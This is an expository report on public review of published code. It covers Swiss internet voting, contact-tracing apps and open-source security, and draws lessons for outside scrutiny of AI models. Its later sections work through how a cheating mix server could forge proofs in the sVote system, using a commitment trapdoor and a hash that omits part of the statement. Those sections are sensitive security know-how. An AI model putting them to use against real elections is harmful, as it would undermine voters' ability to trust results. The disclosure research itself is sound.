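# What public review of contact-tracing and voting code teaches about external scrutiny of AI models

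## Published code, outside review and warranted trust

Source code is the human-readable text from which programmers build software. Its owners often keep it secret, but several governments have published the code of internet voting systems and of the 2020 phone apps that warned people who had been near someone with COVID-19. They hoped that outsiders would find flaws, meaning errors that make a system less secure, private or correct than promised, and that the public would have a reason to trust the result. The Swiss Federal Chancellery, which sets the rules for internet voting, gives both reasons in its official commentary and adds that publication makes the debate depend less on individual people and organisations. Proposals to let outsiders examine AI models rest on similar hopes, and the outcomes for voting and tracing software are already on record.

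### From source code to running service

*High level privacy and security design for NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App* (Levy, 2020) set out the plan for the first British contact-tracing app in May 2020. Ian Levy was technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's computer security agency. He began with a disclaimer: "Code is truth." The document might go out of date as work went on, and the code, which he meant to publish after the first release, would then overrule it. Levy was right to rank the code above its description, but this holds only for the code that runs on the phones and servers, and published source code is not the running code itself.

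A tool called a compiler builds a program by turning its source code into a file of machine instructions, called the built program or binary. Users download that file ready-made, so trusting the source code is different from trusting the program, as Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021) warn in *Reproducible Builds*. Their example is SolarWinds, a company whose Orion software many US government offices used. Attackers inserted malicious code into Orion while the company was building it, so reading the source code would not have revealed the change. The breach became public in December 2020 and reached several branches of government.

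A build is reproducible if everyone who starts from the same source code, tools and components gets a program identical to the last bit. Independent people can then build the program themselves and compare their copy with the distributed one. If the two differ, something other than the published code may have gone into the distributed copy.

An exact match is hard to get, since even a date stamped into the file can prevent one. But it is possible on a large scale. Lamb and Zacchiroli report that by 2021, more than 95% of the roughly 30,000 packages in the development branch of Debian, a free operating system, built reproducibly. Somebody still has to do the comparison, and *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) finds very few independent verifiers, even for software that already builds reproducibly. An outsider also needs to know which version of the source and which tools to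 start from. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) calls a program "verifiable" only if an outsider can recover that information from it.

A user can compare the app on a phone with a fresh build, but outsiders ordinarily can't check the running service in the same way. That service includes the servers, their settings, their secret keys and the people who look after them. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's (2022) ordinance on electronic voting requires the cantons, the states that run the votes, to publish the source code together with evidence that the working programs came from it. Widely used components from other suppliers, such as operating systems, databases and firewalls, are exempt. A separate article requires independent examiners to check the infrastructure and how the operator runs it. One examination that the Federal Chancellery published found, for instance, that certain digital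 certificates did not come from a supplier with Swiss recognition, though they might be just as secure. This is a small point about the operator's arrangements, but reviewers would be unlikely to discover it from the source code alone.

### How outsiders get to see a system

The disclosure rules in the Swiss ordinance also provide a convenient definition of full publication, and review on such terms counts as public review. The Federal Chancellery requires the code to be available online, free, without registration and in good time before use. Anyone may examine, change, compile and run it for non-commercial purposes, and may publish what they find. The canton must also supply the instructions that experts need to get the system working on their own machines. These instructions matter because a large program is much harder to test if outsiders can't run it.

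Owners can also publish code on conditions, such as requiring readers to register, sign an agreement or wait some weeks before disclosing a flaw. A waiting period is reasonable in itself. Under coordinated disclosure, a finder tells the owner first and publishes after an agreed time, so that the owner can repair the flaw before attackers hear of it. But an owner that can sue to enforce the wait has some control over what the public learns. Swiss law lets the owner ask for prompt reports and name a date before which nobody should publish a suspected flaw, but the owner can sue over a breach only if the person has put the code to commercial or productive use. A researcher who only studies the code can therefore publish early without risking a lawsuit from the owner over the breach.

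In an appointed review, the owner or a regulator picks the experts and agrees the terms with them, often with limits on time, scope or publication. Appointed reviewers can examine things that published code doesn't show. The Swiss examiners study the cryptographic design and the software, and they also inspect the infrastructure and test its defences against break-ins. Everyone else has to trust the reviewers' findings unless they publish enough detail for others to check.

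Outsiders can sometimes examine a system without the owner's help. Someone may leak the code. A researcher can also work out what the finished program does from its machine instructions. This is slow, and Lamb and Zacchiroli call it inefficient for detecting malicious code when the source is available, but the researcher is studying the program that people have on their phones and needs no assurance about how it got there. Outside testers, who send requests to a live system and study the replies, also examine the real service, but they see only the behaviour that those requests bring out. A bug bounty, a standing offer of money for reports of flaws that the owner confirms, can reward any of this work, and the Swiss commentary names it as one way for cantons to draw in experts.

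AI models fit this scheme awkwardly because their behaviour depends on weights, numbers set during training that nobody can read line by line like source code. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, a paper on the large language models behind chatbots, uses the term "external scrutiny" to mean outsiders attacking a model to expose its weaknesses, auditing it or researching it. The paper lists six requirements for this scrutiny: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. Access can range from seeing a model's answers to holding its weights and questioning its developers.

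### What a contact-tracing app and a voting system promise

Whether an error counts as a flaw depends on what the software is supposed to do, and this differs between contact-tracing apps and voting systems. A contact-tracing app has to warn people who spent time near an infected person without revealing to anyone else whom they met. Phones with the app send out random-looking identifiers over Bluetooth and store the ones they receive. *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020) describes a decentralised design in which a user who tests positive can upload the identifiers their phone has *sent*. All the other phones download this list and check it against the identifiers they have stored, so the process never reveals to the server who met whom. In a centralised design, the user uploads the identifiers their phone has *received*, and the server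 works out whom to warn, which requires it to be able to link each identifier to a particular installation of the app.

Under Levy's centralised plan, each phone broadcast a permanent installation number, encrypted so that only the server could read it. Health officials could use the central records to refine their estimates of risk and spot attempts to set off false alarms. Troncoso and colleagues objected that such a server could be used to map who meets whom, under pseudonyms that would be easy to link to names. Under either that plan or their own decentralised design, a technically skilled user may be able to work out which contact had the virus, and the decentralised design makes this easier because it reveals when the contact took place. Lewis Silkin's *UK Contact Tracing App Switches Approach* (2020) records that by July 2020 Britain had announced a move to the decentralised model,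 built on exposure notification, a set of phone functions from Google and Apple. Germany and Italy already used that model, while Australia stayed with a central server. If contact records never leave the phone, a reader of the app's published code can check much of what the app promises, apart from whatever the phone's own system software does. With a central server, keeping the promise depends largely on how the operator behaves.

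Voting is harder because keeping votes secret conflicts with letting people check the result. Signed ballot papers would make checking easy but reveal how each person voted, while a sealed machine that announced only a winner would keep the votes secret but leave nothing to check. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026) defines ballot secrecy to mean that nobody, including the organisers, learns how a person voted. It also defines individual verifiability, which means that a voter can check that the system has collected their ballot, and universal verifiability, which means that anyone can check that the result matches the votes in the collected ballots. *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* (2016) divides the checking into steps: voters confirm that the system correctly marked and recorded their choice, and then voters or observers confirm the count.

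Cryptography can deliver both properties. In one method, which the voting system Helios uses, the voter's device encrypts a vote $m$ (1 for yes, 0 for no) as the pair

$$(g^r,\; g^m h^r)$$

Here $g$ is a public number, $h$ is the election's public key and $r$ is a random number, fresh for every ballot, which makes two identical votes look different. All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Multiply two such ballots part by part and the result is

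$$(g^{r+r'},\; g^{m+m'} h^{r+r'})$$

which is an encryption of the sum $m+m'$. Officials can therefore multiply all the ballots together on a public board, decrypt only the product, and publish the total with a proof that they decrypted it honestly. Anyone can repeat the multiplication and check the proof, whatever software the officials used. To stop one official from opening single ballots, the scheme can split the private key among, say, five trustees, any three of whom must cooperate.

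Swiss law requires less than Keeler and Smyth's definition. Under the Federal Chancellery's ordinance, auditors carry out the universal check in an observable procedure, using equipment isolated from the rest of the system; the public need not be able to repeat it. For the individual check, voters compare codes on screen with printed codes they receive by post. According to the official commentary, they can rely on this check if the authorities generated and printed the codes correctly and at least one of four separately run "control components" works as it should. A voter who skips the comparison will not detect a problem. Verifiability thus replaces trust in the whole system with trust in a few named parts. It is also first a property of the design, and Keeler and Smyth note that a secure scheme does not guarantee a secure system, so somebody still has to read the code that implements it.

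### When trust is warranted

Governments that publish code often hope to raise trust, but more trust is a poor goal on its own. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture from March 2009, pointed to the investors who had trusted Bernard Madoff with billions and the parents who had mistrusted a sound measles vaccine. Trust is worth having when it goes to the trustworthy. People's attitudes can differ from what the evidence supports, so a survey in which more people trust an app after its code is published doesn't show whether they should. O'Neill says an audit should give the people under audit a reason to behave well and give non-experts evidence they can use. Published source code does badly on the second requirement, at least directly, because hardly any voter can read a cryptographic protocol.

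*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) offers a test for whether trust in a system is warranted. Trust always concerns a particular promise, which the paper calls a contract, and it is warranted if the system's ability to keep that promise causes the trust. The test is to make the system worse and see whether people trust it less. Trust that comes from an attractive screen design fails, even if the system is good, because people would trust the system just as much if it got worse.

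The test was proposed for AI, but it also suits published code well. Someone who trusts a tracing app because they think a government that publishes its code must have nothing to hide would trust it just as much if the code were full of flaws. Someone else might trust it because competent reviewers, who were free to publish bad news, examined the code thoroughly and reported few problems. If the code had been bad, the reviewers would have reported more problems and this person would have trusted the app less. People who cannot read code can therefore still have warranted trust by relying on reviewers who can, but they need grounds for relying on those reviewers.

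The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, where the trusted party is in fact trustworthy. Because evidence can mislead, a person can have the first without the second. In the cases that follow, warranted trust means trust based on evidence that the system works as promised. This is closer to the encyclopedia's "justified" and more practical, since reviewers produce evidence. In another lecture, hosted by the University of Cambridge, O'Neill remarks that people who have guarantees or proofs do not need trust. A fully verifiable election would come close to that, but much can still rest on trust, as the printed codes and the one honest control component show.

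### Four questions for every case

Public review of code can be judged by whether anyone found a flaw, whether someone would have found it if the code had not been published, whether the owner fixed it in time, and whether people's trust matched the evidence. A case that looks like a success by one of these measures may be a failure by another.

When no one has reported flaws in published code, the code may be good, or no one may have read it. The familiar claim that enough eyes will find every bug assumes that people are actually reading the code. When someone does find a flaw, publication deserves the credit only if other routes would have missed it. The best evidence on that comes from cases in which appointed reviewers had already examined the same code. To be in time, a report must arrive before the polls open or before people start to rely on an app. One that arrives the week after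 an election has mostly historical value.

People can trust a voting system too much or too little. The Federal Chancellery's commentary warns cantons that even insignificant flaws may damage public confidence, and suggests that they call in independent experts to explain how serious a discovery is. Review has succeeded if people lose confidence in a system because reviewers have shown that its operator could alter the result unnoticed. If they lose confidence over a trivial bug, or keep it after a serious one, they haven't learned what the evidence shows.

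## The "many eyes" claim in ordinary open-source software

The claim that enough readers will find every bug comes from *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay that the programmer Eric Raymond presented at a Linux conference in 1997 and published as a book in 1999. Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on. Raymond wanted to explain why Linux, an operating system that scattered programmers were writing over the internet, worked so well. His answer became famous in its short form: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, he put it more carefully, writing that if a program has enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly pin down *almost* every problem, and the fix will be obvious to somebody.

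Raymond's "eyeballs" thus include people who run the program as well as people who read its code. He thought that more people help because each brings different habits and tools, which raises the chance that someone's approach will suit the bug. In an earlier version of the claim, Raymond wrote that every problem "will be transparent to somebody". Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, objected that the person who understands and fixes a problem is usually not the one who first finds it, and he thought finding it was the bigger challenge.

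As evidence, Raymond pointed out that Linux had not collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. This is reasonable evidence for bugs that crash a program, because users run into them. It is much weaker evidence for vulnerabilities, because a program with a security hole can work perfectly for ordinary users.

The short form also fails to distinguish between people being able to read the code, actually reading it, and recognising the flaw when they see it. Publication guarantees only that people can read the code. Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, quotes another sceptic, Elias Levy: "Sure, the source code is available. But is anyone reading it?"

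### A simple model of many readers

Suppose that each reader has a probability $p$ of finding a particular flaw, and that $n$ readers work independently. All of them miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the probability that at least one finds it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a hundred readers at $p = 0.001$, this comes to about 9.5%. A single specialist at $p = 0.5$ has a 50% chance, and it would take 693 of the weaker readers to match that. The figures are illustrative, but they show how much the result depends on $p$, which is the chance that a reader looks at the relevant lines times the chance that they recognise what is wrong. Publishing code lets more people look, but if almost none of them open the file, $p$ stays close to zero.

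The formula also assumes that one reader's failure tells you nothing about the next reader's chances. Real readers went to similar universities and use similar tools, so they tend to miss the same things. Take an extreme case in which half of the flaws are invisible to every available reader, while each reader finds any one of the others with probability 0.002. The average is still 0.001, but large crowds now do much worse:

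| Readers | Chance of finding a flaw if all are equally visible | Chance if half are invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 43% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 50% |

No number of further readers of the same kind will push the last column above 50%. Adding one person with different training might.

### Estimating what nobody has found

If two teams examine the same code separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how much they both missed. The method is called capture-recapture, and biologists use it to count fish: catch some, mark them, put them back, catch some more and see how many have marks. Say that one team finds 10 flaws, a second finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second team caught 4 of the first team's 10, or 40%. If it catches 40% of flaws in general, then its 8 are 40% of the total, which must be about 20:

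$$\frac{10 \times 8}{4} = 20$$

Together the teams found $10 + 8 - 4 = 14$ different flaws, so about 6 remain.

This estimate is much better than treating 14 as the total, but it depends on the same assumptions as the formula for many readers. Some flaws are easier to find than others, and both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the code held another 20 flaws that neither team knew enough to recognise, the estimate would still be 20 when the true number was 40. The estimate is likely to be too high if the teams divide the work, say with one reading the cryptography and the other the network code, because their findings will then overlap little even if few flaws are left. With numbers this small, one shared flaw more or less also changes the estimate a lot. It is 27 with 3 flaws in common and 16 with 5. So when several teams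 find the same flaw, as happened with the Swiss voting code in 2019, it could mean that few others remain or that this one was easy to spot.

Security researchers have argued for years over whether to publish vulnerabilities at all, and the answer depends partly on how often two people find the same one. According to Schryen, Eric Rescorla put the chance of that close to zero. If so, publishing a vulnerability mostly informs attackers, who would probably never have found it, and leaves a huge number of others in place. Andy Ozment studied the operating system OpenBSD and found that different people did discover the same vulnerabilities, which favours disclosure.

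### Is open code safer?

Schryen's study compared eight open-source packages with nine closed ones that did similar jobs, such as the browsers Firefox and Internet Explorer. He took the published vulnerabilities from a US government database as it stood in January 2009 and checked by hand which ones the vendors had fixed. On a severity scale from 0 to 10, the typical open package scored 5.7 and the typical closed one 6.8. The typical share of highly severe vulnerabilities was 30% for open packages and 46% for closed ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.

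Open-source software also had a smaller share of vulnerabilities still unpatched, with a median of 17.6% against 30.4% for closed-source software. But the share varied greatly, even within one company. Microsoft had left 4% unpatched in Office 2003 and 66% in Internet Explorer 7. Schryen concluded that the vendor's policy matters more than whether the code is open.

That conclusion seems right for repairs. For severity, his study is better read as inconclusive than as proof that openness makes no difference. With seventeen packages, only a large effect would have stood out, and the differences he did find were all in the same direction. His data also covered only published vulnerabilities. Owners can fix flaws without disclosing them, and Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) note in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* that this happens more often with closed software, which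 would make closed packages look better than they are.

Raymond's claim also fits poorly with another result. In 12 of the 17 packages, the total number of published vulnerabilities rose in a straight line over time. If reviewers were using up a limited stock of flaws, the line should have flattened. No one published a vulnerability in Apache 2, an open-source web server, until 367 days after its release, and we can't determine from the data whether the code was good or the discoveries came late.

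### How long flaws stay hidden

Raymond predicted that somebody would characterise a problem *quickly*. *The 2020 State of the Octoverse* (2020), a report by GitHub, the largest host of open-source projects, put the typical time before disclosure at 218 weeks, just over four years. A fix then took 4.4 weeks. GitHub said in a footnote that its method probably exaggerates the delay. Vulnerability notices often list every version up to the repaired one as affected, and GitHub measured from the earliest of these, even where the error probably entered the code much later.

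Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues did this more carefully. They traced each fix back to the change that had probably introduced the vulnerability, and checked the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origin people had traced by hand. When they applied it to 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects, the average lifetime was again about four years. It was about two years in Chromium, the code base of Google's browser, and about seven in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's web traffic. Both studies could count only flaws that somebody eventually found.

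The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential curve, which means that an old flaw is about as likely to be found next month as a new one. With an average lifetime of four years, such a curve implies that people find about 6% of flaws in the first three months and half within 2.8 years, while 8% last longer than ten years. A government that publishes its voting code three months before polling day, and does nothing else to attract readers, could therefore expect few of the flaws to be found in that time. More would be found if publication set off a burst of expert attention, but the improvement would be due to that attention.

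### More people or better ones

Linux kernel files that more developers had changed were more likely to need a later security repair, the opposite of what we would expect if more eyes made code safer. In *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, Meneely (2011) examined the 10,454 files in the kernel, the core of the operating system, that developers had changed in the 16 months before a release. He found that 284 of them later needed a security repair. On average, 5.0 developers had worked on each of these vulnerable files, against 2.2 for the rest. Among files that nine or more developers had changed, 44.4% were vulnerable, compared with 2.9% of the others.

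This doesn't show that extra people cause vulnerabilities. Important and complicated files attract many developers, need many changes and probably get more attention from people looking for flaws. Meneely also counted people who *changed* the code, and anyone making a change can break something as well as notice an error.

Readers are closer to what Raymond had in mind. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) studied them in Chromium, where developers review one another's changes. It covered 159,254 reviews and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size. Risky files may simply get more reviewers. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had earlier taken part in reviews that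 fixed vulnerabilities.

General reviewing experience doesn't seem to help reviewers catch security defects the way knowledge of security does. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews* (2021) compared reviews in the related Chromium OS project that had caught a security defect with reviews that had missed one. Developers with more reviewing experience were more likely to miss the defect, perhaps because projects give them harder changes. Reviewers were also more likely to miss a defect when the change touched many files.

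A small core of people finds most vulnerabilities, and a larger crowd finds the rest. Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues (2021), in *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?*, traced 4,756 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the Apache web server, the programming language PHP and Mozilla's programs to 2,193 people and organisations. About 20% of them made about 80% of the reports. Reporting was most concentrated at Mozilla, where 22% of reporters made 78% of reports, and most evenly spread at Apache, where 41% made 59%.

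The best finders were also specialists. Only 83 of the 2,193 had reported anything in more than one of the four projects. Of the 18 people or groups with more than 20 reports on Linux, 13 concentrated on one broad kind of vulnerability. Yet about half of each year's reporters at Linux and Mozilla were new, so a project that relied only on its regulars would miss a good deal. This is the best support for Raymond among these studies, and it fits the long form of his claim fairly well, since that form depends on varied people who are each likely to see something the others don't. However, it doesn't show how many people looked and found nothing.

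### Heartbleed and xz

Two famous cases test different parts of the claim. The first, Heartbleed, was a missing check in OpenSSL that became public in April 2014. A computer could send a server a short message, claim it was much longer, and ask for it back. The server would return the message along with whatever lay next to it in memory, which could include passwords and secret keys. The flaw was shallow in Raymond's sense, because any competent programmer could understand it once someone pointed it out, yet it stayed in released versions for two years. Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* quotes Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, as saying of such cases that "the eyeballs weren't really looking". His organisation responded with a fund, the Core Infrastructure Initiative, to support neglected projects.

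A contributor who called himself Jia Tan deliberately put a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool. He spent more than two years earning the trust of the project's tired maintainer, then released versions in early 2024 that could give an attacker control of some Linux machines. Part of the attack was in files that looked like test data, and the instructions that activated it were only in the release package, not in the code repository that a reader would normally check. Limits on strangers would not have stopped the attack, because it came from an account the project already trusted. Chiang (2026), in *AI 時代開源專案收緊的外部貢獻入口*, a column on how open-source projects treat outsiders, uses xz as an example of this kind of attack.

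Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor because logins on his test machine were taking about half a second too long. He found the cause within weeks of the release, before it had spread beyond mostly experimental versions of Linux. Readers of the source had missed it. But Freund was a curious user running an early version, the sort of person Raymond's long form describes, and he could trace the problem because so much of the system was open to him. He was also lucky, since an attacker who wrote faster code might have escaped detection.

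### AI systems as readers

AI systems can now supply a great many readers, but their first effect on maintainers was bad. The bug bounty for curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, ran from April 2019 to January 2026, confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. According to Chiang, more than 15% of reports were genuine in the early years, but from 2025 fewer than 5% were. curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, blamed a flood of AI-written reports. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk from October, Stenberg (2026) dissects one that described a nonexistent function, a crash that had never happened and an invented debugging session. Somebody has to spend time rejecting each false report, and this is true of any bug bounty, including the Swiss one. Stenberg ended curl's payments to remove the incentive to make reports up.

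The reports then improved. In *ignore the slop*, a post from later that month, Stenberg (2026) calls AI-assisted reports typically accurate and correct, if much too wordy, and says that the project can't in good conscience ignore them. Stenberg describes curl as one of the most widely scrutinised programs in the world, and its developers have long combined human review and outside audits with fuzzing, which automatically feeds the program large amounts of malformed input. AI tools still found real vulnerabilities, which is strong evidence that human reviewers miss some even in heavily scrutinised code. The tools are less good at telling vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs, and many of the reports describe bugs that no attacker could use.

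The Linux kernel has had a similar year. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) describes a graph by Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's leading maintainers, that shows a steep rise in recorded vulnerabilities. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026) quotes maintainers as saying they are "completely overwhelmed". These totals are not comparable with the few hundred a year that earlier studies counted, because since 2024 the kernel team has recorded almost any repaired bug that might affect security. But that change in record-keeping is unlikely to explain a rise that came two years later.

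AI has raised $n$ enormously and, for many kinds of flaw, $p$ too, but it has done less for independence. Stenberg now gets duplicate reports because different people run the same tools on the same code. A hundred people using one model may be closer to one independent reader than to a hundred. If their findings overlap heavily, a capture-recapture estimate of the remaining flaws would be misleadingly low.

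AI has also challenged Torvalds's view that finding the problem is the harder part. At curl, each report takes hours or days to assess, and good reports take longer than bad ones. Confirmed vulnerabilities are usually quick to fix. Chiang notes that AI-written changes to curl's code have caused little trouble, because nobody has to look at a change until it has passed 200 automated jobs. No such filter exists for vulnerability reports.

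Other projects are worse off. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey in which the largest projects suffered most from poor AI contributions and their maintainers named burnout as their top concern. The survey appeared in the same month as Stenberg's more cheerful post, so curl's recovery may not be typical.

Attackers can use the same tools. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working attack. This weakens coordinated disclosure, which relies on keeping a flaw quiet until users are safe. In an open project, the repair can be such a clue, since anyone can see which lines changed before most users have installed the new version. Madhavapeddy proposes repairing and releasing faster,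 which is hard for maintainers who already have more reports than they can read.

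## Switzerland 2019: the voting code that failed public review

In February 2019 Swiss Post, the state-owned postal company, published the source code of an internet voting system it hoped to offer to every voter in the cantons that wanted it. Swiss Post had described the code as certified, but a few specialists found three critical flaws in it within seven weeks. Vulnerabilities in open-source software usually take years to find.

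### From certification to publication

The Spanish company Scytl wrote the voting system, sVote, and Swiss Post ran it for the cantons. Four cantons had used version 1.0 since 2016, under a certificate that covered up to half of their voters. This version offered individual verifiability, which meant that voters compared codes on the screen with codes on a sheet that came by post. To offer internet voting to all its voters, a canton also needed universal verifiability. Under the limited Swiss definition, the auditors' check had to be reliable as long as at least one server-side component followed the protocol. Scytl and Swiss Post proposed sVote 2.1 in 2018 to meet this requirement.

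According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019), the government decided in April 2017 that providers of voting systems must publish their code. The federal ordinance of the time required the code to be "easily obtainable, free of charge, on the internet" and, like its 2022 successor, let anyone study the code and publish the results. It also required systems to be certified before first use. When Swiss Post released its code on 7 February 2019, the government had not yet licensed the system for a real vote.

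To read the code, people had to register and accept Swiss Post's conditions. *How not to prove your election outcome* (Haines, Lewis and colleagues), the fullest account of the flaws, quotes a clause that forbade publishing a vulnerability within 45 days of the last communication with the owners about it. Someone who reported a flaw on the day of the release could not have published it until 24 March. Read literally, the clause restarted the 45 days with every further exchange.

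Critics objected that these terms took away rights the ordinance gave everyone. They also complained that the code was hard to read and poorly documented, which the ordinance didn't allow. The Swiss Federal Chancellery told Swiss Post to review and adapt the conditions. The Chancellery's 2022 ordinance settled the matter in the critics' favour.

By then the conditions had already failed, because copies of the code were circulating online. Sarah Jamie Lewis (Open Privacy, a Canadian research group), Olivier Pereira (UCLouvain, Belgium) and Vanessa Teague (University of Melbourne) refused to sign and worked from one of these copies, which researchers with official access confirmed was genuine. *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019), published on 12 March, showed that someone running one of the system's servers could change votes and still produce a valid-looking proof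 that nothing had changed.

The three had contacted the Chancellery and Swiss Post before publishing and agreed with them on when to go public, so they coordinated disclosure without signing the contract. If they had signed it, and had last exchanged messages with the owners on 12 March, they could not have published before 26 April.

Thomas Haines of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and Rolf Haenni of the Bern University of Applied Sciences independently found the same flaw. More critical flaws turned up within weeks, so the overlap probably meant only that this one was easy for specialists to recognise.

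### Shuffling encrypted votes

Unlike Helios, which decrypts only the total, sVote decrypts each ballot separately, so it must first break the link between ballots and voters. Four servers do this in turn. Each server multiplies every encrypted vote by a fresh encryption of the number 1, which changes its encrypted form but not the vote itself. The server then puts the list in a new, secret order and passes it on. Someone who compares the lists before and after can't tell which vote went where, or whether the server has replaced some of the votes.

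Each server therefore has to supply a proof of shuffle, a mathematical argument that the output list contains exactly the same votes as the input list. The proof must not reveal the order. sVote used a proof designed by Stephanie Bayer and Jens Groth, which works roughly like this for four ballots:

1. The server commits to its secret order.
2. It receives a random number $u$, and the four input votes get the weights $u$, $u^2$, $u^3$ and $u^4$. Each output vote should inherit the weight of the input vote it came from.
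3. The server commits to the list of inherited weights.
4. It proves that this list is a rearrangement of $u$, $u^2$, $u^3$ and $u^4$, in the order it committed to at the start.
5. It proves that the weights make the two lists match. If you raise each vote to its weight and multiply the results together, the inputs and the outputs must give encryptions of the same number.

A server that has replaced a vote can find weights that pass step 4 and other weights that pass step 5, but it has practically no chance of finding one list of weights that passes both. The proof therefore works only if the commitment forces the server to use the same list in both steps.

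### The trapdoor

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. You choose a value and publish a number that hides it but ties you to it. Later you open the commitment by revealing the value, and anyone can check that it matches the number. The commitments in sVote take the form

$$h^r g^m$$

where $m$ is the value, $r$ is a random number that hides it, and $g$ and $h$ are public.

A small example shows how this can go wrong. Do all the arithmetic modulo 23, so that only the remainder after division by 23 counts, and let $h = 2$ and $g = 8$. The powers of 2 return to 1 after eleven steps, so exponents only matter modulo 11. To commit to the value 5 with the random number 4, you publish

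$$h^4 \cdot g^5 = 16 \cdot 16 = 256 \equiv 3 \pmod{23}$$

Now suppose you know that $g = h^3$. The number 3 in that exponent, call it $x$, is the trapdoor. It lets you rewrite $h^r g^m$ as $h^{r+3m}$, so any pair with the same $r + 3m$ modulo 11 will open the commitment. If you would rather have committed to 7, you need

$$r' = r + x(m - m') = 4 + 3(5 - 7) = -2 \equiv 9 \pmod{11}$$

and indeed

$$h^9 \cdot g^7 = 6 \cdot 12 = 72 \equiv 3 \pmod{23}$$

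The published number is 3 in both cases, so nobody can detect the switch.

With numbers this small, anyone can see that 8 is $2^3$. sVote used a prime of more than 600 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from $g$ to $x$ at that size. The commitment is then safe unless somebody knew $x$ from the start, which was possible in sVote. To make a new public number, the code picked a secret random exponent, raised a fixed number to that power and returned the result. That exponent was the trapdoor. Each mixing server generated its own public numbers this way, so the server under examination had itself held the trapdoor. An honest server would have erased it, but an auditor had no way to check.

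Lewis and colleagues described how to use this to change an election result. Suppose the input has two votes for Anna, one for Bruno and one for another candidate. The cheating server outputs one vote for Anna, two for Bruno and one for the other candidate. Anna's original votes had weights $u$ and $u^2$, so the server gives her remaining vote the weight $u + u^2$ and Bruno's extra vote the weight 0. The lists now match because the zero weight removes the extra vote from the check, but that vote still counts in the election. The weights $u + u^2$, $0$, $u^3$ and $u^4$ are not a rearrangement of the originals, but a server with the trapdoor can open the same commitment as the honest list in step 4 and as the false list in step 5.

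For this attack, the server needs the random numbers that voters' devices used to encrypt the votes it wants to replace. It could get them from infected devices, or guess them if the devices generated them badly. In another version, the last server needs nothing from the voters, but someone must have rigged the election's public numbers in advance. *Cheating proof transcripts* contains working false proofs that others could run through the published verifier.

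The repair is fairly simple. The server computes $g$ and $h$ by running a public text, such as the name of the election, through a function that scrambles it. No one then learns an exponent linking $g$ and $h$, and auditors can repeat the calculation. Scytl adopted a standard method of this kind. Lewis and colleagues considered the method appropriate but had not seen the new code. They also warned that the election's other public numbers needed to be generated the same way.

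### A proof that left out what it proved

On 25 March, Lewis, Pereira and Teague published another report, *How not to prove your election outcome* (2019), about the proofs that the servers had decrypted the votes correctly. Their longer paper with Haines reused the title.

In a classic proof of this sort, the prover fixes some numbers, the verifier replies with a random challenge, and the prover has to answer it. Without a verifier, the prover can compute the challenge with a hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable number. This is safe only if the input includes the whole statement the prover wants to prove. Otherwise the prover can compute the challenge first and then choose a statement to suit it. sVote's decryption proof left part of the encrypted vote out of the hash input.

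The numbers from the trapdoor example will do again. Let the secret decryption key be 3 and the public key $2^3 = 8$. If $C$ is the first half of an encrypted vote, an honest server removes the encryption with the factor $D = C^3$. To prove that $D$ is right, it picks a random $a$, computes $B_0 = 2^a$ and $B_1 = C^a$, hashes $D$, $B_0$, $B_1$ and the public key to get the challenge $c$, and publishes $z = a + 3c$. The auditor checks that

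$$2^z = B_0 \cdot 8^c \quad \text{and} \quad C^z = B_1 \cdot D^c$$

The hash omits the number $C$, so a cheat can choose $C$ last. The cheat starts with $a = 2$, so that $B_0 = 4$, and makes up $B_1 = 2$ and $D = 16$. If the hash gives $c = 5$, then $z = 2 + 15 = 17$, or 6 modulo 11. The first equation holds, since both sides equal 18. The second becomes $C^6 = 12$, which the cheat solves with $C = 6$. Both checks pass, even though the true factor for $C = 6$ is $6^3$, which is 9 modulo 23, and not the 16 that the cheat claimed. If the hash had included $C$, choosing $C$ afterwards would have changed the challenge $c$, and the solution would no longer have worked. Lewis (2019) goes through the same steps in a set of slides.

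This attack is cruder than the trapdoor attack. The false decryption almost certainly produces nonsense, so a cheating server could spoil votes for a particular candidate but could not turn them into votes for someone else. The server would again need the voters' random numbers.

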